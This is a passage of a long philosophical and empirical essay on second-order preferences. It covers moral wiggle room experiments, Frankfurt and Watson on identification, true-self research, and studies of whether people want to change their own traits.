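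The constrained shopper avoids the truth only when it might stop her from buying grapes she would otherwise buy. If she thought there was a 60 per cent chance of harm, her rule would forbid the grapes and she would get nothing. She would then look into the matter, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the truth would let her buy them, which makes it worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Rabin concludes that making people face unwelcome facts can change what they do, even if those facts were already freely available. Making more information available can backfire, since people may pick out the parts that suit them. Getting people to think about a principle before they know whether it will be inconvenient also helps. He adds that if people held themselves fully responsible for what they chose to find out, those with moral constraints would behave much like those with moral preferences, so his result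 depends on people not scrutinizing those choices too closely.

A constrained shopper's morality is sincere. If she finds out that the growers exploit their workers, she gives up the grapes even when nobody is looking, so her morality isn't ineffectual in Hanson's sense. But she doesn't want what the other shopper wants. Rabin's model doesn't specify how she feels about this. She might find her scruple a nuisance, or she might wish that she cared about the workers themselves, as Lewis wished that he enjoyed praying.

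### Moral wiggle room

Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), ran an experiment that tests Rabin's distinction. In the ordinary version, each participant could either take $5 and leave a stranger $5, or take $6 and leave the stranger $1. According to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (2025), only 26 per cent took the $6.

In the other version, participants saw their own payments but not the stranger's. The $6 option might leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Anyone who wanted a fair result had a reason to click, but only 56 per cent did, and the share who made the selfish choice rose to 63 per cent. Apparently, many people who would have given up a dollar to be fair were happy not to find out whether they needed to.

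Others have repeated this result many times. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), Larson and Capra confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were trying to impress the experimenters. In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when participants received the information.

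In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (2024), about two thirds of participants stayed ignorant. The option of not knowing raised selfish choices by about 21 percentage points when the other person supported the opposing party, and by about 32 points when they supported the same one. People therefore seem to show some of their extra kindness to their own side out of a duty they are glad to escape. But *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) reports no such effect when participants could take bribes, where it may be less clear that taking the most money breaks a rule.

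Some people may leave the button alone for reasons other than protecting a selfish choice, such as boredom. They will also take the $6, because that is the only difference they can see. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, separated these reasons by having 878 people make several decisions over ten days. Some decisions divided money between the participant and a charity. Others divided it between two charities, so participants could not gain by staying ignorant.

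| Decision | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| Own money against a charity's | 23% |
| A fair or an efficient split between two charities | 20% |
| One option simply gave a charity more | 13% |

People avoided the information almost as often when none of the money could be theirs. Some may dislike choosing between fairness and efficiency, and the 13 per cent who didn't click to see the information even when there was no trade-off were probably not paying attention. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only 21 per cent fitted the pattern of a person making excuses: they clicked in both other situations, and they had been generous when they could see what the charity would get.

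Tho Pesch and colleagues also compared what each person did with and without the excuse. Sixty-one per cent made the generous choice both times and 19 per cent the selfish choice both times. Another 17 per cent were generous only when the facts were shown to them, while 3 per cent did the reverse. The sums were small, and less generous people were more likely to drop out, so the true share of generous people is probably lower. Even so, most participants gave up money when they had an easy excuse not to, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that the wish to do good has little effect outside people's reputations.

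In the same study, participants more prone to guilt were less likely to choose selfishly when they had the option of not knowing. Those who used not knowing as an excuse scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on guilt-proneness. If guilt only made people hide their selfishness from themselves, we might expect the most guilt-prone to use the excuse most. These results support Yudkowsky's view that guilt is some evidence of what a person wants, at least on average, though they don't show that any particular guilty person will change.

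### Wanting to have a good heart

Larson and Capra's participants had little reason to impress anyone, but they may have wanted to think well of themselves. *Self-Esteem, Moral Capital, and Wrongdoing* (Dal Bó and Terviö, 2008) presents an economic model of this motive. A person in the model enjoys giving in to temptations, such as bribes, but also enjoys believing that she has "a good heart". She doesn't know whether her unconscious impulses reject temptation, but she would like to be the type of person whose impulses do, which is close to a second-order preference.

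In the model, a person can choose whether to try to resist temptation, but not whether she succeeds. A good type always resists, while a bad type always gives in if she doesn't try and sometimes gives in even if she does. So when she tries to resist and succeeds, she learns something about her type, but she would learn nothing if resisting were entirely up to her.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is good. A good type always resists, while a bad type resists 60 per cent of the time if she tries and never if she doesn't. If she tries, the chance that she resists is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent. If she resists, she can then put the chance that she is good at 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. If she gives in, she knows she is bad. If she doesn't try, she will learn for certain which type she is, with an equal chance of each.

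Her average confidence afterwards is 50 per cent either way, since 0.8 × 62.5 = 50. On average, trying to be good doesn't raise her opinion of herself, but only makes her less likely to find out the worst. Dal Bó and Terviö conclude that she will give up the bribe for the sake of self-esteem only if she dislikes taking risks with her self-image. Under the right conditions, each success then makes her keener to resist next time, because she has a better opinion of herself to protect. They call this opinion moral capital. An official who takes a bribe during an economic crisis may lose it and go on taking bribes after the crisis ends. Her record would then reflect the change in her self-image and be poor evidence of what she had wanted before the crisis.

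She has no audience but herself, so her motive isn't display in the ordinary sense. But her satisfaction comes from believing that she is good, and a false belief would satisfy her just as much. She could sincerely say she wants a better character and still not press the button in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment. People who exaggerate how often they go to church may also be protecting their self-image.

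### Ideals that others impose

Hanson argues that people profess ideals because doing so benefits them. But some professed ideals seem only to harm the people who profess them. For example, some people sincerely believe that sex outside marriage is wrong, keep having it, and feel terrible afterwards. One explanation, called preference inversion, is that other people have threatened or shamed them into professing the opposite of what they want, and that they have come to believe it. In that case, the ideal benefits the group, or whoever runs it, and harms the believer.

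Supporters of this idea compare such people to subordinate male chimpanzees. A dominant male may attack a subordinate who courts a female, and primatologists have seen a subordinate cover his erection with his hand when a dominant male appears. Humans have more to hide, because others also judge them by what they say and seem to feel. It may be safer to disown a desire than to conceal it every day. Similarly, an army benefits if its soldiers have learnt to want an honourable death, though the soldiers themselves gain little from wanting it.

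The chimpanzee, however, gives no sign of disapproving of his own desire. His behavior shows that threats can make an animal hide what it wants, but the theory requires threats to change what a person thinks is worth wanting. Pressure can do that too, but it is hard to tell which ideals arose this way, because almost everyone learns their ideals from people with some power over them.

Parents also put pressure on children not to live on sweets. A child may experience this as coercion and later discover that the parents were right. One critic of the theory said that as an adult he decided to eat as many sweets as he liked, and found that he disliked eating more than a small amount. A defender replied that the moralising itself makes sweets so tempting, which is why advertisers call desserts "sinful", and that his own toddler, whom he tried not to pressure about food, often left sweets unfinished.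 Both had relaxed the pressure and watched what happened, which is a sensible test, but one adult and one toddler are weak evidence, and a desire that appears when pressure stops may be one the person would later regret.

The test also gives different results for people with the same belief. One woman who leaves a strict church may, after a few years, no longer see anything wrong with sex before marriage. Another may leave the same church and still want to wait because she thinks waiting would make her marriage closer. Only the first woman's ideal depended on the church's pressure, though she held it just as sincerely while she was there.

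### Telling a sincere ideal from display

The simplest way to test whether someone is acting for show is to remove the audience. If a man gives to charity only to impress his colleagues, his giving should stop when it becomes anonymous, as Hanson's list of conditions implies. But a man who keeps giving anonymously may still be doing it to admire himself. A useful second test is to offer him free information that may be unwelcome, such as whether his favourite charity does any good. If he avoids finding out, and he isn't usually careless about such things, he probably cares more about feeling generous than about helping.

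Neither test shows whether he wants to have different desires. A test of that would offer people a choice of two treatments in complete secrecy. One would remove a temptation, and the other would remove the scruple that makes them resist it. A person who professes the ideal purely for show would have little reason to choose the first, except to avoid getting caught. Someone who regards morality as a nuisance would want the second, since it would let them give in to the temptation without guilt. Lewis would presumably have chosen to lose his reluctance to pray rather than his sense that he ought to.

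Someone who would choose to be rid of a temptation might want to be a better person, or might mainly want to think well of himself. To see how these motives could be told apart, suppose a father says he wants to be more patient with his children, and he can choose between two futures. In one, he becomes calmer but notices every remaining outburst, and so thinks of himself as impatient. In the other, he stays as he is and forgets each outburst by bedtime. Choosing the first would be strong evidence that he wants to be patient. Nobody can offer him exactly this choice, but his wife can offer to tell him in private whenever he loses his temper, and he can accept or refuse.

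## Does the higher-order preference speak for the real person?

A father may sincerely want to be patient and still shout at his children most evenings. His temper is part of him too, so we need a reason to call the wish more truly his than the shouting. Frankfurt gave one in 1971. On his account, the father identifies with his desire to stay calm because he wants that desire to be the one that moves him. He can therefore disown his temper, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving, and say that the man who shouts isn't really him.

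### Watson's objection

Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires moves him to act. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could also be a wanton about their second-order desires. Suppose the father wants to be moved by calm but also wants to be moved by anger, because he half believes that children should fear their father. He has two conflicting second-order volitions, and he might not care which prevails. If he doesn't, we can't tell from either one who he really is.

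Watson argues that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict can only "increase the number of contenders". The father had two contending desires, calm and anger. He now has a third, and we still need to know why it should count as what the father himself wants. A third-order desire in favour of the second-order one wouldn't help, because he could be indifferent about that as well, and the same problem would arise at every higher order.

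Frankfurt foresaw the regress. He joked that common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from climbing to ever higher orders. But he thought a person could stop without being arbitrary by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so he has no further questions about them.

Watson answered that if committing oneself decisively just means refusing to form desires of a still higher order, stopping there is arbitrary. If instead the commitment makes a desire a person's own, the higher orders aren't needed, because people can commit themselves to actions as well as to desires, as the father could by resolving to speak gently tonight.

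Watson thinks people usually decide by asking what is most worth doing, and the answer may be something they had no desire to do. A woman whose brother needs a kidney may decide to give him one of hers, although the idea had never appealed to her. She will then want her resolve to prevail over her fear, which is a second-order volition. But she has this volition because she judged the donation worth making, and that judgement would be hers even if she never thought about her desires.

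### Valuing and wanting

Watson bases his own account on the difference between valuing something and merely wanting it. He traces the idea to Plato, who held that reason has its own desires for whatever it judges good. David Hume thought that reason only works out how to get what we already want. Watson agrees with Plato that to think something good is already to want it, but he adds that people can also want what they don't think good at all. His examples are a mother who suddenly feels like drowning her screaming child, and a squash player who is losing badly and longs to hit his opponent with the racquet. Both see nothing good in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

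Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that lead them to judge what to do, all things considered, from their motivational system, the considerations that actually move them. The two must largely overlap, because someone who never felt inclined to act on a supposed value wouldn't really hold it. People act unfreely when a motive that is independent of their values moves them against their judgement. For Watson, someone's values are the principles and ends they would defend as part of a good life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves.

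A person's conscience can conflict with their values. Watson imagines someone who has learnt to think that divorce is always wrong. She no longer sees any justification for staying in her marriage, yet she still recoils from leaving. The thought that divorce is wicked may still occur to her, and she may feel guilty if she leaves. But she no longer holds the judgement behind her aversion, and on Watson's account the aversion is now no more one of her values than hunger is.

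Appetites also don't always conflict with values. Watson suggests that people would be uneasy about living on tasteless capsules and never feeling hungry. They value eating partly because they enjoy satisfying an appetite, so without hunger they would lose something they value. Lewis had a similar reason for wanting to delight in prayer.

Watson argues that values have an authority that second-order volitions lack, because people can reject one of their values only by relying on others. The woman might give up her rule against divorce because she cares about honesty, for example. If she rejected all her values at once, she would have no point of view left from which to reject them. This argument avoids the regress because it doesn't need a highest level. But it shows only that she must have some values, not that each of them is more truly hers than her strongest desires are.

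According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later accepted that his account was too strict, since someone can freely do what they don't think best because it is fun or thrilling. A guest who stays at a party until three in the morning, knowing he should go home, needn't feel that something alien to him kept him there.

### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt took up Watson's objection in a 1987 essay. Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that he admitted his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", but still denied that it was arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone adding up a column of figures could check forever, but it is sensible to stop once they keep getting the same answer and have no reason to expect a different one. In the same way, a person can stop asking about his desires when he finds no conflict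 and expects none. By deciding in favour of a desire, he makes it fully his own. A rival desire may persist, but it then conflicts with him and no longer just with another of his desires. In Frankfurt's example, a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success and notices a jealous wish to hurt him. If he sides with the wish to congratulate, the jealousy becomes external to him, though he still feels it.

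The comparison with arithmetic supports Watson's view more than Frankfurt's. We can reasonably stop checking a sum because it has a right answer, and getting the same result twice is evidence that we have found it. If the father reflects repeatedly and always sides with calm, that may be evidence that calm is better. But then his wish gets its authority from being a sound judgement of value, as Watson said. If there is nothing for him to be right about, his reflections show only that he keeps giving the same answer.

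Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, describes an agent who endorses one of his desires without any doubt and, when asked why, says he just feels like it. Frankfurt allowed people to identify with a desire for no reason at all, so this man identifies with his, even though his decision is as arbitrary as rolling a die. Chen would drop the requirement that people be wholehearted. A dieter can side with her wish to avoid cola while she is still ambivalent about it, and Chen counts this as a weaker form of identification that is enough for her to act freely.

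In 1992 Frankfurt changed his account again, saying that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with their higher-order attitude towards it. He defined satisfaction as having no tendency to change one's condition. Satisfaction is not a further desire or belief, so it needs no higher-order endorsement, and the regress stops. But people can also lack any tendency to change because they are depressed, bored or resigned. Frankfurt tried to exclude wantons by requiring some reflective awareness of one's own state, but an addict who fully understands his condition and has given up would still count as satisfied.

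A person's satisfaction with their attitudes also doesn't show where those attitudes came from. In *Free Will*, Watson (1982) asked about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like the lives it has planned for them. They may want exactly the desires they have and feel no inclination to change. Watson admitted in a footnote that his own account had the same problem, since the state could condition people's values too.

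Frankfurt also came to think of inner division as a kind of illness. The philosopher David Velleman objected with the case of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thought the Rat Man became ill because he tried to disown the hatred, which is close to the cure Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that a person who represses a desire hides it from himself, while a person who refuses to identify with a desire can be fully aware of it. That distinction is fair, though a father who says his temper isn't really him may find it easier to put off dealing with it.

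Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that being of two minds can even contribute to a person's wellbeing. A woman who takes a job abroad and leaves her ageing mother behind might be worse off, and a worse daughter, if she felt no pull to stay. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed that Frankfurt's interest had shifted over 25 years from the question of when people are responsible for their desires to the question of what makes a mind healthy. Being at peace with a desire may well be good for someone, but it doesn't follow that the desire is more truly theirs.

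Eleonore Stump, in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988), proposed a different repair. She kept Frankfurt's two orders but added, following Thomas Aquinas, that someone has a second-order volition only if their intellect presents the desire in question as good. This answers much of Watson's complaint, because a volition based on a judgement is more than an extra urge, but it does so by adopting his idea that judgements about value come first. Stump also allows that the judgement may be hasty, ill-informed or irrational, and it is not obvious why a volition based on such a judgement should represent the real person.

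### Should people act on second-order preferences?

A second-order preference might still count for something when a person decides what to do, even if it has no special claim to represent the real self. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2011 that second-order preferences bear only on actions that would change a person's preferences or keep them as they are. He rejected both the view that they override first-order preferences and the milder view that they add weight to the first-order preferences they favour.

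One of Bruckner's characters, Kara, wishes she preferred spending her money now to saving it. Suppose she actually prefers to save, and has this wish because she envies her carefree friends. If her second-order preference overrode her preference for saving, she should go out and spend the money, but she would still be an anxious saver afterward, with less money. Her wish does give her a reason to do things that might change her, such as setting aside a little each week to waste. In the same way, Ruth's wish that she preferred prayer to novels gives her a reason to pray tonight only if praying would help her come to like it, as Pascal would have expected.

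Bruckner's argument is harder to apply to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. If a man wants his desire to work to prevail this afternoon, he gets what he wants only if he works, so his volition bears directly on what he does. Even so, it may add no weight of its own. Suppose he gives working a weight of 3, because of a deadline, and going out a weight of 4. Adding 2 for his volition would make working win by 5 to 4, but he has that volition because of the deadline, so this would count the deadline twice. The volition should add something only if he has a further reason for it, for example that he is tired of being someone who always gives in. Bruckner himself concludes that second-order preferences belong in the same ranking as all the others, where a person can weigh them like anything else they care about.

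In 1980, A. C. W. Bethel gave an example in which the second-order desire is the one to give up. He imagined wanting things like Porsches while also wanting to be rid of such desires. He wrote that he might conclude he ought to try to get rid of the second-order desire, because "it is spoiling my fun". His reason is that he would enjoy life more, which would be an equally good reason if he had never thought about the order of his desires. So even if his conclusion counts as a third-order desire, the example doesn't show that he should follow it because it is of the highest order.

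### When conduct is better than the ideal

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he finds he can't and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he scolds himself for being weak. Huck presumably wanted his sense of duty to move him, so on Frankfurt's account, his sympathy for Jim is an outside force that overcame him. Watson's account has much the same result, because Huck, unlike the woman who recoils from divorce, still accepts the principle he fails to act on.

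The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argued in 2003 that Huck deserves moral credit for what he did. On the river, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never concludes that slavery is wrong. He therefore protects Jim for a good moral reason, even if he would never call it that. In earlier work with Timothy Schroeder, Arpaly suggested that a motive reflects more of a person the better it fits with the rest of their beliefs and desires. By this test, Huck's sympathy reflects much of him, because his friendship with Jim affects much of what he notices, enjoys and does. If the father shouts because he generally thinks that other people waste his time, his temper also fits with the rest of him, and he can't easily disown it.

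A follower of Frankfurt could reply that Huck does something good without identifying with it, and that people may deserve credit for such acts. But Frankfurt meant to use identification to determine when someone acts of their own accord. If Huck deserves credit for acting on a desire he rejects, it is no longer clear what his act lacks because he doesn't identify with that desire.

Larry, a character invented by the blogger Alicorn, presents a similar difficulty. He grew up believing that homosexuality is gross and wrong. He is attracted to his friend Ted and desperately wants not to be. His desires have the same structure as those of an addict who wants to be rid of her craving. Alicorn finds it natural to side with the addict's higher desire, but she thinks most of us would describe Larry as a gay man whose upbringing has attached an alien second-order desire to him. Watson's account supports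 that description only if Larry still feels disgust but no longer holds the beliefs behind it, and he does still hold them. Watson's own paper includes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and Watson treats the man as estranged from those inclinations.

One reader of Alicorn's essay proposed that Larry really wants to do the right thing and is mistaken about what that is. If he stopped believing that homosexuality was wrong, he would no longer mind his attraction to Ted. This explains why Larry's case seems different from that of the addict, who would have plenty of reasons to quit even if she saw nothing immoral in drugs. But the proposal depends on Larry's belief being false, and people who share his religion will say it is true.

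Another reader pointed out that the orders can easily be swapped. Suppose Larry is disgusted by the thought of sex with a man, but likes Ted so much that he wishes he weren't. Now the disgust is the first-order reaction, and the higher-order wish favors his feelings for Ted. Both descriptions could be true of Larry at the same time, in which case no single higher-order preference represents the real Larry.

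### The belief in a good true self

Perhaps we side with the addict's higher desire and against Larry's only because we disapprove of heroin and not of homosexuality. Psychologists have found that people's judgements about the self work roughly like this. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) had 130 participants read about 12 people who had changed. Four had changed for the better, such as a neglectful father who became a devoted one, four for the worse, and four in neutral ways, such as switching to another kind of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self", meaning the deepest part of their being, or from a "surface self" learned from society and other people. They were more likely to see the true self in good changes than in bad ones.

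Which changes counted as good depended on the participant's politics. In a second study, 201 liberals and conservatives read about eight more changes. Four were in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy, and four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to treating women as equals. Participants tended to see more of the true self in changes towards their own side's values.

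Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that the effect accounts for once other measured effects are set aside.

| Effect on judgements about the true self | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change (choosing true or surface self) | 39% | 20% |
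| Type of change (rating on a scale) | 33% | 22% |
| Match between the change and the judge's politics | 4% | 35% |

The effect of good and bad changes was smaller in the replication but still large. The effect of politics was far larger than in the original, and the margins of error don't overlap. Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let people call themselves independents, and American politics had changed by 2022, when they collected their data. Any of these might have contributed. Lee and Feldman also checked whether people simply see the true self in whatever society approves of. The correlations with perceived social norms were positive but weak, mostly between 0.07 and 0.30.

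According to Lee and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #372*, however, participants saw less of the true self in neutral changes than in either good or bad ones. For example, they apparently saw more of a man's true self when he became cruel than when he changed his computer. So people seem to think that all moral traits are central to who someone is, and that good ones are the most central.

The belief appears in several countries. In 2018 Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia and found an effect of similar size in all four countries. They also found the effect among Americans who had a low opinion of other people in general.

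None of these participants had to know what the person in the story wanted to want. But in their third study, Newman and colleagues described a man with a conflict like Larry's, who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on the attraction would be wrong. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see the attraction as his true self.

### Second-order desires in praise and blame

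An older set of experiments suggests that people do care about second-order desires. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, gave 189 Yale students stories about people who did something good or bad, either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. For example, a man called Jack might smash the window of a car that had parked too close to his, or give a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather. The students blamed people less for impulsive bad acts than for deliberate ones, but praised impulsive good acts about as much as deliberate ones.

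Pizarro and colleagues suspected that the students were making assumptions about what the characters wanted to want. A man who smashes a window in a rage probably wishes he weren't so angry, whereas a man overcome by sympathy is probably glad to be sympathetic. They tested this with 47 students by adding stories in which the character would rather not have had the impulse. In these stories, Jack got less praise for his generosity, and characters who rejected a bad impulse got even less blame than usual.

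In a third experiment, 37 students rated how far each character wanted to have his impulse, from 1 (really didn't) to 9 (really did). The average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad acts. Once Pizarro and colleagues adjusted for these ratings, the difference between praise and blame largely disappeared. They concluded that people assume others have good second-order desires. The figures support a weaker claim, since 5 was the neutral point on the scale. On average, the students thought that a man who did wrong on impulse neither wanted the impulse nor wanted to be without it. The adjustment also can't show which judgement came first, because students might have decided to excuse a man first and then assumed that he disliked his temper.

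The second experiment is better evidence, because Pizarro and colleagues chose what the students knew about the character's wishes. But they acknowledge that students may have read the wish as regret, and people generally blame someone less if he is sorry.

### Knobe's three Sandras

Joshua Knobe, one of the psychologists' co-authors, now argues that second-order desires have nothing to do with how people pick out the true self. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, makes the argument with three versions of a woman called Sandra:

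- Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people think the craving is not part of her true self.
- Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Knobe expects people to see the aversion as part of her true self, although she rejects it.
- Sandra is a student who thinks she should concentrate on one subject but keeps staying up at night to read about another. She wants to stop wanting to study the second subject. Most people, Knobe reports, locate her true self in the desire she is trying to lose.

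Knobe thinks people side with whatever draws Sandra towards the good, and lean towards the unreflective urge when neither option is better. If they judged by second-order desires, they would side with her wish in every version. He suggests philosophers went wrong because they relied on examples such as addiction, in which the desire a person rejects is usually bad.

But the versions differ in other ways. The Sandra with an aversion to heroin wants to lose it only as a means of fitting in, like the sleepy person who wished they liked a soft drink. If her friends took up tennis instead, she would be glad of the aversion. The Sandra who craves heroin wants a different life. People might discount the wish to fit in because it is shallow, not because heroin is bad. The student who reads about a subject late into the night unprompted seems to love it, and people may reasonably suspect that her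 resolution to study something else comes from her parents. A fairer test would vary how deeply Sandra cares about her second-order desire and keep everything else the same.

Knobe's view can be reconciled with the finding that people praised Jack less when he rejected his generous impulse. Someone could think that Jack is generous deep down and still give him less credit for an act he would rather not have felt moved to do. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) proposes that beliefs about a good true self also explain the pattern in praise and blame. On this account, people excuse the man who smashes a window because they think the rage isn't really him, and they can think so without considering his second-order desires. But that alone wouldn't explain why telling the students about those desires changed how much they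 praised and blamed him.

### What people's judgements can settle

Frankfurt and Watson asked what makes a desire someone's own, and most survey participants could be wrong about that. But both philosophers relied on readers agreeing that the addict's craving is foreign to her. If readers agree mainly because they think heroin is bad, their agreement is poor evidence that her second-order volition, or her system of values, makes the craving foreign. The theories might still be true, but they would need support from cases where readers have no view about which desire is better.

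The influence of politics raises a further doubt, because a liberal and a conservative may know the same facts about Larry's mind and still disagree about which part of him is the real one. Either at least one of them is misperceiving him, or "the real Larry" is partly a way of saying which life would be better for him. Knobe leans towards the second reading of how people ordinarily use the idea. In 2011 he discussed the real case of Mark Pierpont, a supporter of the "ex-gay" movement who was himself attracted to men. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe wrote that people's views of Pierpont's true self will depend on whether they think a gay life is valuable.

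The writer Noah Millman answered that Pierpont would probably say his real self was the one in conflict, since both the desire and the effort to suppress it were his. This seems right about many of the people in this dispute, including the father who shouts. He has a good reason to change his temper even if it is his own, because it frightens his children and he loves them.

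## Do people change themselves when they have the means?

The father who shouts at his children could work on his temper by taking a course, promising to pay his wife $20 every time he shouts, or taking a pill if one is ever invented. If he turned down every offer of help, we might doubt that he wants to change as much as he says. Economists and psychologists have made similar offers to thousands of people, and many declined.

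A refusal is hard to interpret, though. Suppose patience would be worth $2,000 to the father, and a course would cost him $300 in fees and lost evenings. If he thinks the course has a 10 per cent chance of working, it is worth 0.1 × 2,000 = $200 to him, so he declines. He would also decline if he were certain it would work but valued patience at only $200. Or he might value patience highly and trust the course, but fear that it would make him a different person. His refusal shows a weak second-order preference only if he expected the course to work and had no such fear.

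### Which traits people want to change

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In *Goals to change personality traits* (2014), Hudson and Roberts found that the vast majority of people want to change some of these traits. *You Have to Follow Through* (2018), by Hudson, Briley and colleagues, reports that between 85 and 95 per cent of people say on rating scales that they want more of each trait. When researchers ask people an open question, such as whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds name something. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because it takes little effort to tick a box saying that one would like to be more organised.

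These wishes overlap with second-order preferences but are not the same. An anxious woman who wants to be calm may mainly want to lose an unpleasant feeling. A man who wants to be more conscientious may want to feel like working or may only want the work done.

People are less likely to want to change the most obviously moral traits than some others. When Hudson and colleagues invited 377 American students to choose traits to work on over a semester, 60 per cent chose emotional stability, 53 per cent extraversion and 48 per cent conscientiousness. Only 19 per cent chose agreeableness, which includes compassion.

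In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people how much they wanted to change on a range of traits, and asked 958 others who knew them well how much they wanted those people to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for how much of each trait people already had. That adjustment can't rule out complacency, because someone may rate both his honesty and his calmness at four out of five, and think four is enough for honesty but not for calmness.

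Leach and Iyer (2023) suggest that people's wish to see themselves as good and consistent can outweigh their wish to improve. A man who wants to be more honest has to admit that he is sometimes dishonest, but he can want to be less anxious without admitting to any wrongdoing. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the friends and relatives, who had less need to protect his good opinion of himself. Perhaps they could see that his anxiety made him miserable and thought he was already honest enough.

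Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, gave people a more consequential choice. They first asked 2,792 German-speaking adults how much they wanted to change on 24 "character strengths", such as bravery, humour and forgiveness. On average, people wanted more of all 24. Then 1,018 of them, randomly assigned to a training programme, each chose one of the five strengths they most wanted to increase and worked on it for eight weeks. An even split would have given each strength about 4 per cent of the choices. Self-regulation got 16 per cent, zest 14 per cent and hope 12 per cent. Honesty got 3 per cent, kindness and spirituality 1 per cent each, and fairness less than 1 per cent.

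People who choose self-regulation, a favourite option, want to act more often on the desires they approve of. This is close to a general second-order volition, but we can't infer from their choice which desires those are, since an embezzler also needs self-control. People seem keener to live up to the aims they already have than to acquire better ones.

People usually most wanted to increase the strengths they lacked. Spirituality was the exception, since those who already had more of it were the ones who wanted more, both in this sample and among 6,787 English speakers. This would make sense if devotion raises people's standards for themselves. This finding also means that someone with Lewis's complaint about prayer is likely to be fairly devout already. For moral traits in general, Gander and Wagner report that Sun and Goodwin found only a weak link between lacking a trait and wanting more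 of it.

People who want to be morally better often expect to benefit. Sun and other colleagues asked 952 people what changes would make them more moral. Participants were more motivated to make changes that they thought would be good for themselves and, to a lesser extent, for others, according to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023). For some of them, a better character may be a means to something else, as liking the soft drink was for the sleepy person. But a clear conscience is also a benefit, so expecting to benefit doesn't prove that someone wants a better character merely as a means.

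### A pill for kindness

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. They also had people rate how fundamental each trait was to a person's identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest of the 19 traits, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. The more fundamental people thought a trait was, the less willing they were to take a pill for it. For example, they would rather improve their concentration than their ease in company. The worry they mentioned most was authenticity.

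Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain people's reluctance to take enhancements. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

Robin Hanson took the study to show that few people want to improve their empathy. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) objected that the study doesn't support this at all, because Riis and colleagues asked about drugs. The objection is fair. A woman might hope to become kinder by visiting her neighbours and listening to them without wanting a drug to make her kinder, just as many people want a lasting marriage but not one that depends on an attachment drug. Her refusal would show that she cares how she becomes kinder, which is itself a preference about her preferences.

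Riis and colleagues found that this reluctance was easy to reduce by changing how a drug was advertised. More people were interested in changing a fundamental trait when an advertising line presented the drug as enabling them to be who they were than when it presented the drug as enhancing them. With the enabling line, they were no less willing to change fundamental traits than other traits. This fits the widespread belief that a person's true self is good. A man who thinks he is kind at heart has no use for a pill to make him kind, but he might accept one that removed whatever stops him from acting kindly.

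The participants in these studies had no pill to take, so their answers were guesses about what they would do. Some may have been describing the kind of person they want to be, one who doesn't need drugs.

### Paying to have fewer options

Commitment devices allow a more practical test, because researchers can offer real ones and count how many people accept. However, they test a slightly different wish, because a person who locks up his money wants to spend less but may not mind that he enjoys spending.

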